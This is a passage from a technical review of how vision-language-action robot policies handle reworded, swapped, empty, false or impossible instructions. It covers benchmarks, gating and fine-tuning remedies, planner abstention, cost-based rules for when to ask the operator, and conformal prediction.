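Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs on π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, so about 21 would have passed their significance test by chance. On tasks from the model's final round of training, 44% of the pairs differed significantly by at least 18 points, far more than chance would produce. On other tasks only 5% did, which chance might explain. Deliberately convoluted wording cut success from 97% to 47% on the tasks from that final round but made no measurable difference on the others, where success was already about 50%.

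The policy therefore seems to react to wording mainly where training has made it depend on the words. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) likewise found, across twelve combinations of policy and LIBERO suite, that rewording reduced success only where the task needed the instruction.

This makes a good score on reworded instructions hard to interpret. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of altered LIBERO tasks, Watts and Cui note that success held up under paraphrases but also under nonsense, because the policy repeated a memorised movement either way. Results also depend on how much the wording changes. According to *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), LIBERO-PRO might replace "pick up the mug" with "grab the mug", while LIBERO-Plus might call a plate "the flat surface used for holding food". Changes like the one in LIBERO-Plus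 lowered the scores of ten VLAs by 14 to 50 points. In August 2026, *SG-WAM* reported 81.7% success under LIBERO-Plus's language changes, 2.2 points above the best competing policy. To tell whether such a policy follows the meaning of an instruction, researchers would also have to ask it for something different in the same scene.

Even a benchmark's standard wording can vary. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) counts just 40 base instructions in the four suites that LIBERO-Plus uses for training. *CoBoVLA* (2026) found that some versions of the LIBERO software take their instructions from a field where five of the ten Goal tasks are worded differently, so two laboratories can test the same policy on different sentences.

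Everyday requests are harder for these policies than the benchmark's standard instructions. Watts and Cui showed 37 people videos of 12 tasks and asked them to request each task from an eight-year-old, an adult and a robot. π0 succeeded in 23.0% of trials with the participants' wording and 36.1% with the standard instructions. The size of the gap is uncertain because each task had only one standard instruction.

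### Why some policies follow a swapped instruction

Other tests seem to contradict the evidence that policies rely on scene shortcuts. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave policies the instruction for another task in the same scene. Where only the instruction identified the task, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 97% of trials. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) obtained 92% and 96% with two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. All three results come from LIBERO-Goal, where ten trained tasks share one kitchen.

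In scenes whose layout identified the task, OpenVLA-OFT never completed the swapped task. Xie and Alanwar also trained a single policy on both these scenes and scenes whose layout did not identify the task. The policy learned to use instructions only in the second kind, where it followed the swapped instruction in 98% of trials, compared with 0% in the first.

A policy can also ignore visual information and rely on the words. When Xie and Alanwar marked every training image with a visual tag for its task, the policy never learned to use the tag, because the words were already enough to identify the task.

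The number of tasks per scene is only part of the explanation. In the episodes where OpenVLA-OFT never followed the swapped instruction, π0.5 followed it 28% of the time and completed neither task 42% of the time. Xie and Alanwar attribute this difference to the policies' training.

A policy can also follow a swapped instruction in LIBERO-Goal without finding the object. It was trained on all ten instructions in that kitchen with the objects near their usual positions, so it can succeed by repeating one learned movement for each phrase. When Zhang and colleagues used LIBERO-PRO to move the objects in the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT completed none of the tasks and π0.5 completed 33.2%.

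Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, built a benchmark around this distinction. They measure how much a set of training scenes leaves for the words to settle with what they call scene entropy:

H = − Σ p(s) Σ p(t | s) · log₂ p(t | s)

where s is a scene and t a task. It is 0 bits if every scene has one task and 1 bit if every scene has two equally common tasks. The four LIBERO suites together score 0.880 bits, of which the ten tasks in the Goal kitchen contribute 0.83. RoboFollow has 75 tasks in six scenes and scores 3.782 bits, equivalent to about 14 equally likely tasks per scene.

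Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine policies on these scenes and tested them on familiar tasks, familiar instructions after the objects had changed places, and new combinations of familiar words. Their intent score counts attempts at the right task, even if the robot fails to complete them. For tasks that depended on spatial relations such as "to the left of", π0.5 scored 99.1% on familiar tasks and 45.5% after the objects changed places, while π0 fell from 98.2% to 0.0%. For tasks that depended on colour, size and shape, π0.5 scored 100% on familiar tasks, 77.5% after the objects changed places and 32.4% with new combinations of words.

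π0.5 was using the words, since its average score over all the tests fell from 55.7% to 12.3% without them. But it seems to have used many instructions as labels for whole movements. Putting several tasks in each scene makes a policy depend on the instruction, and a memorised label is enough to meet that need. Training might discourage memorised labels if the objects also changed places and the words appeared in many combinations. Guo and colleagues propose this but have not tested training on more varied layouts.

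Their results come mostly from simulation with simple objects. In a small trial on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions it was trained on and 6 of 40 with new ones, though the two sets of instructions did not describe matching tasks.

### Training the policy to depend on the words

Lian and colleagues' remedy is to reward the policy during training for the quantity

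log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v)

which is large when the instruction makes the recorded action much more probable than the image alone does. If the image alone gives emptying the coffee jug a probability of 0.99, the instruction can add at most log(1 / 0.99) ≈ 0.01. For a recording of someone emptying the stock jug, with a probability of 0.01, it can add up to log(1 / 0.01) ≈ 4.6. The rare recordings, in which the words matter, therefore count for more.

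To compare the two cases, the method adds 64 trainable tokens, or units of input, that pass information from the VLM to the part that generates movements. In one pass through the model, these tokens come before the instruction and can draw only on the image. In a second pass, they come after the instruction and can draw on both. The robot needs only the second pass when it is operating, so the method does not slow it down.

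LangForce raised success over the same model with ordinary training from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa and from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, which simulates real-robot test setups. The extra tokens alone accounted for 2.3 points of the 11.3-point gain on SimplerEnv. On a real arm that had to pick one of four vegetables, success rose from 71 to 97 of 120 trials. With a block of a colour missing from training, success rose from 2 to only 9 of 30 trials.

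Guo and colleagues found no such benefit on RoboFollow's colour, size and shape tasks. LangForce had an intent score of 65.1% on familiar tasks, 6.3% after objects changed places and 18.6% with new combinations of words. A model of the same design without LangForce scored 67.9%, 6.3% and 31.1%. This is probably because the reward only requires that the instruction can be identified from the action, so a policy can fully satisfy it by going to a different remembered place for each phrase.

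A better VLM did not solve the problem either. Qwen3-VL answered 19 of 20 questions about these scenes correctly, compared with 1 for the VLM underlying π0.5, but the model built on Qwen3-VL still scored just 6.3% after objects changed places.

Training on paraphrases is simpler, and it helps a policy handle changes in wording. *CoTinyVLA* turned the 40 base instructions into 800 variants, and removing these variants from training lowered success under LIBERO-Plus's language changes by 12.3 points without affecting results on the other tests. But the π0 model that Watts and Cui studied had also learned from paraphrases, and changing one word could still shift its success rate by up to 61 points.

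### Comparing the movement with and without the instruction

Other repairs leave the policy's training alone. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduced LIBERO-CF, which assigns new but feasible instructions to LIBERO scenes, and a method called CAG, which exaggerates the instruction's effect on the movement:

ṽ = v + w · (v − v₀)

π0.5 refines noise into a movement in small steps. The model predicts a step v with the instruction and a step v₀ without one, and the robot uses v + w(v − v₀). If the instruction changes a sideways step from 1 unit to 3 and w is 0.5, the robot uses 3 + 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 4 units.

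This cannot help a policy that ignores the instruction completely, because v and v₀ are then the same. It can make an instruction shortcut worse, since it also exaggerates the pull towards the remembered place. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 reached a moved can of alphabet soup in 21 of 50 trials without CAG and in 5 of 50 with it. In most of the other 45 trials with CAG, the robot closed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place.

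Their own method, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), uses the two routes from the blocking experiment. It adjusts each step the model predicts by adding five times the instruction's effect through the image and subtracting the instruction's direct effect.

| Version of π0.5 | Original LIBERO, success | Objects moved, reached / success | Different task requested, reached / success | LIBERO-CF, reached / success |
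|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.7% | 62.6% / 31.7% | 44.6% / 29.6% | 17.7% / 12.3% |
| With CAG | 87.7% | 61.1% / 29.6% | 47.7% / 32.1% | 24.7% / 17.9% |
| With PSG | 95.2% | 76.5% / 44.7% | 50.4% / 34.3% | 30.9% / 18.2% |

The two middle columns come from LIBERO-PRO. PSG improves results on every altered test in the table and does slightly worse on the original tasks, but more than four in five attempts on LIBERO-CF still fail. On LIBERO-Plus scenes with a changed layout, success fell from 85.8% with the unmodified policy to 82.5% with PSG. PSG also depends on the model having located the object. It made no difference for a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name π0.5 did not reliably connect to the right part of the image.

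The method in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also strengthens the effect of language relative to a prediction made without language. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it reached 78.7% of moved objects and 58.8% of targets when the task changed. Both results were somewhat higher than PSG's, but the method needs extra training.

### Rewriting the instruction

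If a policy works with some wordings and not others, a language model can rephrase the operator's request in wording that works. Watts and Cui scored 5,453 combinations of task and phrase on π0 and had a language model condense the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". Another model then uses the rules to rewrite the request once, before the robot moves.

On 12 tasks that were not used to develop the rules, rewriting the requests raised π0's success rate by about 4 to 6.5 percentage points from a baseline of 23% to 26%, a relative gain of 16% to 27%. π0.5 improved from 93.6% to 97.8% on LIBERO tasks from its final training round but did not improve on others. Rewriting took roughly 4 to 20 seconds, depending on the model.

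Averaging over wordings works less well. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* tested a method that gives the policy several paraphrases and executes the resulting movement closest to all the others. The method did not recover the lost success because the policy had learned only one of those wordings, and the movements it produced for the others could determine which movement was executed.

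Rewriting an instruction can also hide an ambiguity, as a planner can. Watts and Cui discarded eight of their 23 significant results for π0.5 because a general word such as "bottle" might have matched more than one object in the scene. A rewriter that replaces "the bottle" with the name of a particular bottle may raise the success rate while picking one the operator didn't mean. The rewriter would be safer if it changed the wording only after something else had established which object the operator means.

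### Why the movements do not reveal ambiguity

Comparing a policy's movements for each reading of an instruction can fail to reveal ambiguity if the policy relies on a scene shortcut. Suppose the operator says "empty the jug". The robot could compute movements for "empty the coffee jug" and "empty the stock jug" and ask a question if they differ. A policy with a scene shortcut would produce the same movement for both, so the robot would treat the choice as making no difference and empty whichever jug people usually emptied in training.

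Comparing a policy's behavior across paraphrases would cause the opposite error. π0.5 behaves so differently for "stove" and "hot plate" that this check could report an ambiguity in a kitchen with only one stove. Sampling several movements for the same sentence is no better, because the proportion of each movement in the samples may reflect how often it appeared in training.

Hesitation isn't reliable evidence either. In the coffee-making test, π0.5 often stopped early when "red" and the position of the red object called for opposite movements. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* suggests that the two signals cancelled out. An onlooker might think the robot was unsure what the person wanted, even though the instruction was clear.

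Asking the operator does not solve the problem if the policy cannot use the answer. A planner might detect that "the jug" is ambiguous, ask which one, and correctly pass on "empty the stock jug". A policy that has learned to act on the scene instead of the instruction would still empty the coffee jug.

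## When a policy acts on a missing, false or impossible instruction

Sometimes a robot should do nothing. The speech recogniser may have dropped the operator's words, the microphone may have picked up a conversation between other people, or the operator may have asked for something that isn't there. A policy trained only on demonstrations has never learned to stay still in these cases.

A policy moves even when the instruction is empty or impossible because its training recordings don't show what to do in those cases. Each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the person has completed the task, so every image and instruction in the training data is paired with a movement. Some engineers also delete the moments when the robot is stationary.

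In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, but the policy still reached for where the bottle usually stood and grasped at the air.

### Six policies with nothing to do

Jang and colleagues measured how often policies move when they should hold still. They took 20 starting states from each of the ten tasks in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen, 200 in all. They ran each policy from these states with the same random seeds and changed only the instruction, so a consistent difference between sets of runs must come from the instruction.

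The robot could carry out three of the nine kinds of instruction: the original instruction, a paraphrase of it, and the instruction for another of the ten tasks. It should have held still for the other six: an empty instruction, "do something", the string "xxx", unrelated remarks such as "the coffee is hot", requests for absent objects, and impossible requests such as "eat the cream cheese".

The usual success rate counts only the requested task, but Jang and colleagues checked after every step whether the robot had completed any of the ten tasks. They counted a robot as holding still only if it completed no task, touched nothing and kept its gripper within 5 centimetres of where it started.

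They tested six checkpoints, which are saved versions of trained policies. The last three columns of the table show how often each checkpoint completed a task in the kitchen when nobody had asked for one.

| Checkpoint | Success, original instruction | Completed a task, empty instruction | Completed a task, "do something" | Completed a task, "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
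| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by the researchers | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Every checkpoint moved the robot in every one of these episodes. SmolVLA rarely completed a task, but with an empty instruction its gripper went to the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes. When told to "do something", it usually touched nothing but still moved its arm, typically by about 40 centimetres.

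With an empty instruction, the researchers' own version of GR00T completed one of the ten tasks in 63% of episodes, but it completed the task that the starting state came from in only 6.5%. The usual success rate counts only that task, so it would have missed most of this behavior and made the robot look almost inactive.

The checkpoints defaulted to different tasks. π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 of the 200 episodes with an empty instruction, while NVIDIA's version of GR00T most often put it on top of the cabinet. Both started from the same scenes, so the difference must come from the policies and their training.

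Jang and colleagues gave the impossible requests only to the two GR00T checkpoints. Neither ever held still, and one completed some task in 61% of episodes and the other in 73%. When the request named an absent object, as in "turn on the television", the researchers' version completed a task in 63.5% of episodes. The two checkpoints' success with swapped instructions showed that the words determine which task they do, but the words don't determine whether they start one.

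These results all come from one simulated kitchen with no hazardous tasks. They measure unrequested movement and provide little evidence of how much harm it would cause.

### Three attempts to keep the robot still

The simplest safeguard is to block all movement until an instruction arrives. Jang and colleagues calculated from their recorded episodes that this would have prevented the 188 unrequested tasks π0.5 completed when the instruction was empty, but not the 180 it completed when the instruction was "do something" or the 173 when it was "xxx". They then tested three other remedies.

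Jang and colleagues first tried putting the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. This never made any of the six checkpoints hold still. Three of them performed more unrequested tasks, and SmolVLA's success rate on valid instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The policies had learned to associate sentences with movements, and they treated the added sentence the same way. The researchers tried only this wording.

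The second remedy, a gate, compares the policy's first action chunk for the given instruction with the chunk it produces for an empty instruction, using the same image and random noise:

d = (1/T) · Σ ‖(aₜ − aₜ⁰) / s‖

Here aₜ is the movement at step t with the given instruction, aₜ⁰ is the movement with an empty one, T is the number of steps in the chunk, and s rescales each dimension of the movement by how much it normally varies. If d is above a threshold τ, the robot acts. Otherwise it holds still for the whole episode. To set τ, the researchers varied only the random noise for a single instruction, measured the distances between the resulting chunks, and took the 95th percentile.

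For the researchers' version of GR00T, the threshold τ was 1.18. The median distance was 0.23 for "do something", 0.18 for "xxx" and 2.67 for valid instructions, so the gate separated valid instructions well from the other two. For five of the six checkpoints, the gate kept the robot still in at least 96% of episodes without a task and wrongly stopped it on at most 5% of valid instructions.

The gate failed with π0.5, letting through 34% of the "xxx" episodes and blocking 22% of valid instructions. Most of the blocked instructions were for three tasks, including the one π0.5 performs most often with no instruction. If a policy would put the bowl on the plate anyway, asking it to do so hardly changes its first movement, so the gate treats the instruction as missing.

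The gate checks whether an instruction changes the robot's movement, and an impossible instruction can also change it. Jang and colleagues did not test the gate on absent objects or impossible actions. The gate also works only at the start of an episode. By step 75, GR00T's action chunks for different valid instructions were so similar that 95% of the pairs fell within the threshold.

The third remedy was to add the missing examples to the training data. While fine-tuning GR00T, the researchers replaced 15% of the instructions with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and set the correct action for those samples to no movement. They trained three policies this way, each with a different random seed. In 1,800 episodes with an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx", none of the three completed a task, and they almost never touched anything. Their success rate on valid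 instructions stayed about the same.

Two of the three policies still drifted, making tiny movements that added up over 300 steps, so the arm often ended up more than 5 centimetres from where it started. Depending on the input, one policy held still in 87.5% to 100% of episodes and another in only 1% to 57%.

All three policies failed when the instruction named an absent object. They never held still, and they completed some task in 66% to 70% of episodes, slightly more than without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had taught them to recognize inputs that contain no task. "Turn on the television" looks like a task, so a policy has to check the scene to detect that there is no television.

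### False premises in a familiar scene

In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) studied instructions that sound like ordinary tasks but rest on something false. They altered LIBERO instructions in four ways: adding contradictory requirements, naming an absent object or destination, misstating where something is, or asking for something physically impossible. This produced 1,413 instructions, which they ran with and without an added request to check the task's premises, for 2,826 test tasks in total. For every run, they also ran the same policy from the same starting state with the valid instruction.

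All eight VLAs completed the original task less often when the instruction was false. OpenVLA's completion rate fell from 78.7% to 22.5%, while π0.5's fell only from 94.5% to 77.2%. When the instruction contradicted itself, π0.5 still completed the original task 93.8% of the time.

A policy may complete fewer tasks without having detected a problem with the instruction, since unfamiliar wording alone can make it fail. The robot may also have kept trying and missed, which Hou and colleagues call "Failed Persistence". To look for this, they compared a policy's movements on the valid and false tasks in cases where it had completed only the valid one.

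In those failures, the gripper still made 59% to 74% of its usual approach to the original object, averaged over each policy's runs, and its movements shrank by only 13% to 37%. Individual runs varied widely, so some failures may have been real departures from the task.

The researchers also compared the paths over the first 20 actions, using a score that is 1 for identical paths and about 0.65 for paths 4 centimetres apart. The policies averaged between 0.65 and 0.85. This is weaker evidence, because any two movements from the same starting position stay close together for a while.

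Asking the policies to check an instruction's premises had mixed effects. It reduced π0-FAST's completions by 20.8 percentage points when the instruction was false and by 38.8 points when it was valid. OpenVLA's completions fell by 5.4 and 20.2 points, respectively. For these two policies, the extra text mostly disrupted normal work, much as the prefix did in Jang and colleagues' tests.

### Planners that fill in what is missing

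A VLM planner can write "I don't see a mug", which an ordinary VLA can't do. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested how often planners use this ability. Its benchmark, RoboAbstention, pairs 1,250 images from five robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Abstention includes refusing, explaining the problem and asking a question.

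The table gives abstention rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the six main models tested, and for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's robot planner.

| Problem | Example | Instructions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object is absent | "Give me the rubber duck" | 1,250 | 75.2% | 31.7% |
| Several objects fit | "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table" | 420 | 6.0% | 1.9% |
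| Object or place unspecified | "Move that over there" | 1,246 | 20.5% | 2.6% |
| Depends on personal taste | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 | 31.8% | 60.3% |
| Physically impossible | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 50 | 26.0% | 6.0% |
| Robot lacks the ability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 1,067 | 44.8% | 19.6% |
| Contradictory | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 837 | 36.3% | 16.6% |
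| Already done | "Turn off the monitor", when it is off | 957 | 28.5% | 7.0% |
| All | | 6,069 | 39.0% | 16.5% |

The six models did worst when several objects fitted the description, abstaining an average of 2.6% of the time. Yeke and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's failures by type. In the largest group, 964 responses, the model picked one plausible target without asking. In another 430, it invented an object that was not in the picture. More reasoning did not help. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of instructions with reasoning turned off and 9.8% at the highest setting.

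Some of these apparent failures may be reasonable. One benchmark template can produce "pick up the red bowl" in a scene with two red bowls, even if either bowl would do. The benchmark also counts a plan to search for a missing object and then pick it up as a failure to abstain, although a real robot might well find the object on a shelf outside the picture.

The standard prompt also told the model to be "action-oriented" and to describe what it would do to complete the task, but did not mention that the model could decline. Yeke and colleagues tried other prompts on 1,000 of the instructions. One listed the situations that call for abstention, another gave an example of each, and a third did both.

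| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| List of situations | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

These gains show that the models can produce the right kind of answer, but not that they became better at telling bad instructions from good ones. RoboAbstention contains no valid instructions, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%.

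Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 instructions in a home are faulty, and that a new prompt makes the planner abstain on 94% of those, up from 18%, but also on 10% of the valid ones. The planner would catch 47 faulty instructions instead of 9, but it would also refuse or question 95 valid ones, and the operator might soon turn the feature off.

The labels can also be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the tested models, described the objects in each image, then fixed rules picked out possible problems and templates turned these into instructions. If the description missed a mug, the benchmark could wrongly label a request for that mug as impossible. Yeke and colleagues checked the model that sorted responses into acting and abstaining, and it agreed with human judgments on 97.5% of 200 responses, but this check did not test whether abstaining was correct.

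The tests date from May 2026 and do not include Gemini Robotics ER 2 or the GPT-6 models, so the percentages may not reflect how current planners perform.

### How much searching justifies "not found"

RoboAbstention gives the planner one picture, but a robot in a real home has to decide how long to look before reporting that something is missing. VLN-NF, the navigation benchmark by Su and colleagues, tests this decision. In each pair of instructions, one names an object that is in the specified room and the other names a plausible object that is not. The robot must reach the room, search it and declare the object found or not found. A language model wrote the false versions and a VLM checked that the object was absent. People reviewed 5% of the pairs and found errors in fewer than 2% of those.

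Bayes' rule shows why the search matters. Suppose the operator is wrong about an object's location one time in seven, the estimate from the memory study that Su and colleagues cite. If the robot has checked 70% of the places where the object could be, and would have recognised it in any of them, the probability that it is absent is

(1/7) / (1/7 + 6/7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.36

The object is still more likely to be in the room than not. After the robot has checked 95% of the places, the probability of absence rises to 0.77. DUET, a navigation policy trained on demonstrations and adapted to this benchmark, saw 69.5% of the objects in the room on average. Su and colleagues explain that demonstrations of searching contain no clear signal that a search is finished, so policies that imitate them tend to stop searching early.

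Their own system, ROAM, uses a trained policy to reach the room and then a language model to direct the search. An object detector checks whether the target is in view, and software estimates how much open floor lies in each direction to steer the robot towards unsearched areas. In buildings it had not seen in training, ROAM reached the right room and made the right decision in 37.6% of episodes, compared with 33.8% for DUET. ROAM reached the room in 58.6% of episodes, so its decision was right in about 64% of those, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

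The benchmark's main score is much lower, at 6.1% for ROAM and 4.2% for DUET. An episode scores zero unless both the room and the decision are right. Otherwise its score is

C · min(p/ℓ, ℓ/p)

where C is the share of the room's objects that the robot saw, p is the length of its search and ℓ is the length of a reference search. A robot that saw 80% of the objects but travelled twice the reference distance would score 0.4. As written, the formula also penalises a robot that spots the object as soon as it enters the room, so a low score does not always mean a bad search.

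ROAM sometimes reported that an object was missing when it was there. In 55.7% of those errors the robot had never reached the right room, and in 31.0% it had trouble recognising the object. A message such as "I couldn't find the plate" would therefore be more useful if the robot also said where it had looked.

### Training a policy to reject an instruction

Engineers can also train a VLA to answer in words. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do What?* with a method they named Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA). They started with LLARVA, a VLA that produces its movements as text, and recordings of nine simulated tasks. In some recordings, they replaced the instruction with a false one and the movement with a written reply. If the task was to close a jar and the new instruction was to close the blue safe, the correct output became "I don't see a safe in the current scene. Do you mean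 jar?"

Training still aims to make the recorded outputs more probable, but some of those outputs are now objections. About 65% of the episodes had plausible but mistaken requests, like the one about the safe, inserted at a tenth of their steps. Another 20% contained absurd requests, such as opening "the top elephant", which the model learned to refuse without suggesting an alternative.

IVA detected every plausible mistake in the test. It also detected every absurd request in seven of the nine tasks and 80% in the other two. The ordinary LLARVA model, which nobody had trained to object, detected none. On valid instructions, IVA succeeded 42.7% of the time and LLARVA 38.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Hsieh and colleagues do not report how many of IVA's failures on valid instructions were needless objections.

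The near-perfect detection may also overstate what the model learned. IVA cannot reject the word "safe" in every scene, because the word is valid in one of the other tasks. But it could learn which words go with each kind of scene and reject the rest, without looking for the named object. A harder test would put a safe next to the jar, or ask the robot to close the jar after removing it from the scene.

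Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method, *RationalVLA*, at about the same time. A VLM takes the scene and the instruction and outputs one of two learned markers, "act" or "reject". The "act" marker carries information about the task to a separate policy, which produces the movement. They trained the model on more than 14,000 faulty instructions, covering wrong colours, wrong shapes, absent objects, impossible movements, unsafe requests and nonsense. They made many of these by changing a word in a valid instruction, such as "blue" to "orange" in a request to push the blue block. If no training scene contains an orange block, the model can learn to reject the word "orange" without using the camera.

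The RationalVLA test gives the robot a faulty instruction, then a series of valid ones. RationalVLA had a 14.5% higher success rate on the last task in the series than the best competing system and completed 0.94 more tasks on average. These scores exclude the faulty instruction, so they measure whether the robot can still follow valid instructions after a faulty one, not how often it rejects faulty ones.

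VITA-E, a system for humanoid robots, keeps the robot still by default (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025). Its vision-language model begins every response with a marker for speaking, acting or stopping, and the part of the system that generates movements runs only after the marker for acting. The researchers taught the model to speak without moving by using recordings in which someone asks a question. To teach it to stop, they inserted commands such as "Stop!" at random points in recorded tasks.

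This lets the robot reply to a remark such as "the coffee is hot" without moving its arm, an option that ordinary demonstrations leave out. But training attaches the marker for acting to every recording of a physical task and includes no examples of physical tasks that the robot should decline. The VLM still has to learn from other data to answer instead of reaching when the operator asks for a jug that isn't there.

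## Deciding whether to act or ask

A robot that can speak must decide when a question is worth interrupting the operator. It can assign a penalty to each possible mistake and to asking, then choose the option with the lowest expected penalty, as CLIPS does when it chooses an action.

In the kitchen, suppose that wrongly emptying the stock jug has a penalty of 100, because it ruins the soup. Wrongly emptying the coffee jug has a penalty of 5, and asking a question has a penalty of 1. Assume for now that the operator always answers correctly.

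| Robot's belief | Empty the coffee | Empty the stock | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% that the operator means the coffee | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 1 | Empty the coffee |
| 90% that the operator means the stock | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 1 | Ask |

The robot is equally confident in both rows, yet it should act in one and ask in the other. In general, it should empty a jug without asking only if its belief that the operator means that jug exceeds

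1 − (cost of a question) / (cost of wrongly emptying that jug)

which is 0.80 for the coffee and 0.99 for the stock. By this rule the robot should check even when the operator says "the stock" and its belief rises to 0.98, as in the earlier example, because the remaining doubt costs 0.02 × 100 = 2. An operator who would find that irritating could set the cost of a question at 3, and the robot would then obey at once.

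Some systems ask whenever they are uncertain enough, however serious a mistake would be. BALI, the cooking assistant in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, asks when the entropy of its belief, −Σ P(g) log P(g), exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The entropy is about 0.33 in both rows of the table, so BALI would ask in both cases or in neither. Usefully, the penalty jumps after each question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which makes the robot less likely to ask several questions in a row.

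*Act or Clarify?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to people, testing whether they ask more clarifying questions when they are more uncertain and when their available actions have a low expected payoff.

### Answers that may be wrong

Real answers can be vague or mistaken. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, include this in their calculation for a simulated robot that has just failed at a task. The robot can act on its own diagnosis, for example by gripping harder, or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair costs 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. The simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

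acting: p · 1 + (1 − p) · 11 = 11 − 10p

asking: 3 + 0.80 · 1 + 0.15 · (11 − 10p) + 0.05 · 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The expected loss from asking still depends on p, the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, because the robot falls back on that diagnosis after an unhelpful reply. Asking and acting have equal expected losses at p ≈ 0.59, so the robot should ask if it is right 40% of the time and act if it is right 80% of the time. This threshold rises to 0.82 if a question adds a loss of only 1 and falls to 0.24 if it adds 6. At 10, the robot should never ask.

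The same correction applies to the jugs. If the robot is 90% sure that the operator means the stock and misunderstands one answer in 20, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 5 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 ≈ 1.7, still well below the 4.5 from emptying the coffee without asking.

### Overconfident judges

These calculations work only if the robot's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that it is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. Vision-language models are often poorly calibrated.

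Pathak and Krishna gave six open VLMs images of failed attempts and asked for the cause. On failed grasps, Qwen2.5-VL reported a confidence of 50 out of 100 every time. Cosmos-Reason2 reported 100 every time, even when it answered "cannot be determined". How often models chose that answer also depended on its position in the prompt's list of options. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type that the researchers checked, it was chosen 78% to 100% of the time when listed last, but only 0% to 6% of the time when listed first.

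The models were no better at deciding when to ask. As the researchers raised the stated penalty for a question from 1 to 10, Qwen2.5-VL always asked, while Llama-3.2 asked in 19% to 29% of cases. A single question raised four models' accuracy to between 70% and 81%, from no better than always guessing the most common cause. But two of the four had trouble when the simulated person described the problem in everyday words instead of repeating the listed cause, and Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 79% to 54%. The models were small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on a model's measured accuracy instead of its reported confidence.

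Asking the same model repeatedly does not solve the problem. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) tested six configurations of newer small models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, by having each classify household instructions ten times as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. All ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the configuration. When full agreement is this common, it can't distinguish a 90% probability from a 99% one, and in the stock jug example that difference determines whether the robot should ask.

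### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction uses examples with known answers to determine how far to trust the model's probabilities, so those probabilities do not need to be accurate.

1. Collect examples in which the right option is known, such as 19 instructions with the action that each operator wanted.
2. For each example, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model thought the right option unlikely.
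3. Choose an error rate ε and sort the N scores from smallest to largest. Take the score in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 examples and an error rate of 10%, this is position 20 × 0.9 = 18.
4. For a new instruction, keep every option whose score is no higher than that one. If the 18th score is 0.7, keep every option with a probability of at least 0.3.
5. If exactly one option remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask.

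This works because the right option for the new instruction also has a score, which makes 20 in all. If the new instruction comes from the same source as the examples, that score is equally likely to rank in any of the 20 places, so it ranks in the first 18 at least 90% of the time. Whenever it does, the robot has kept the right option.

If the model is overconfident, it will sometimes have given the right option in the examples a very low probability. That raises the 18th score, so the robot keeps more options and asks more questions. Even with a poor model, the robot is wrong no more often than the chosen rate.

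### KnowNo and the two bowls

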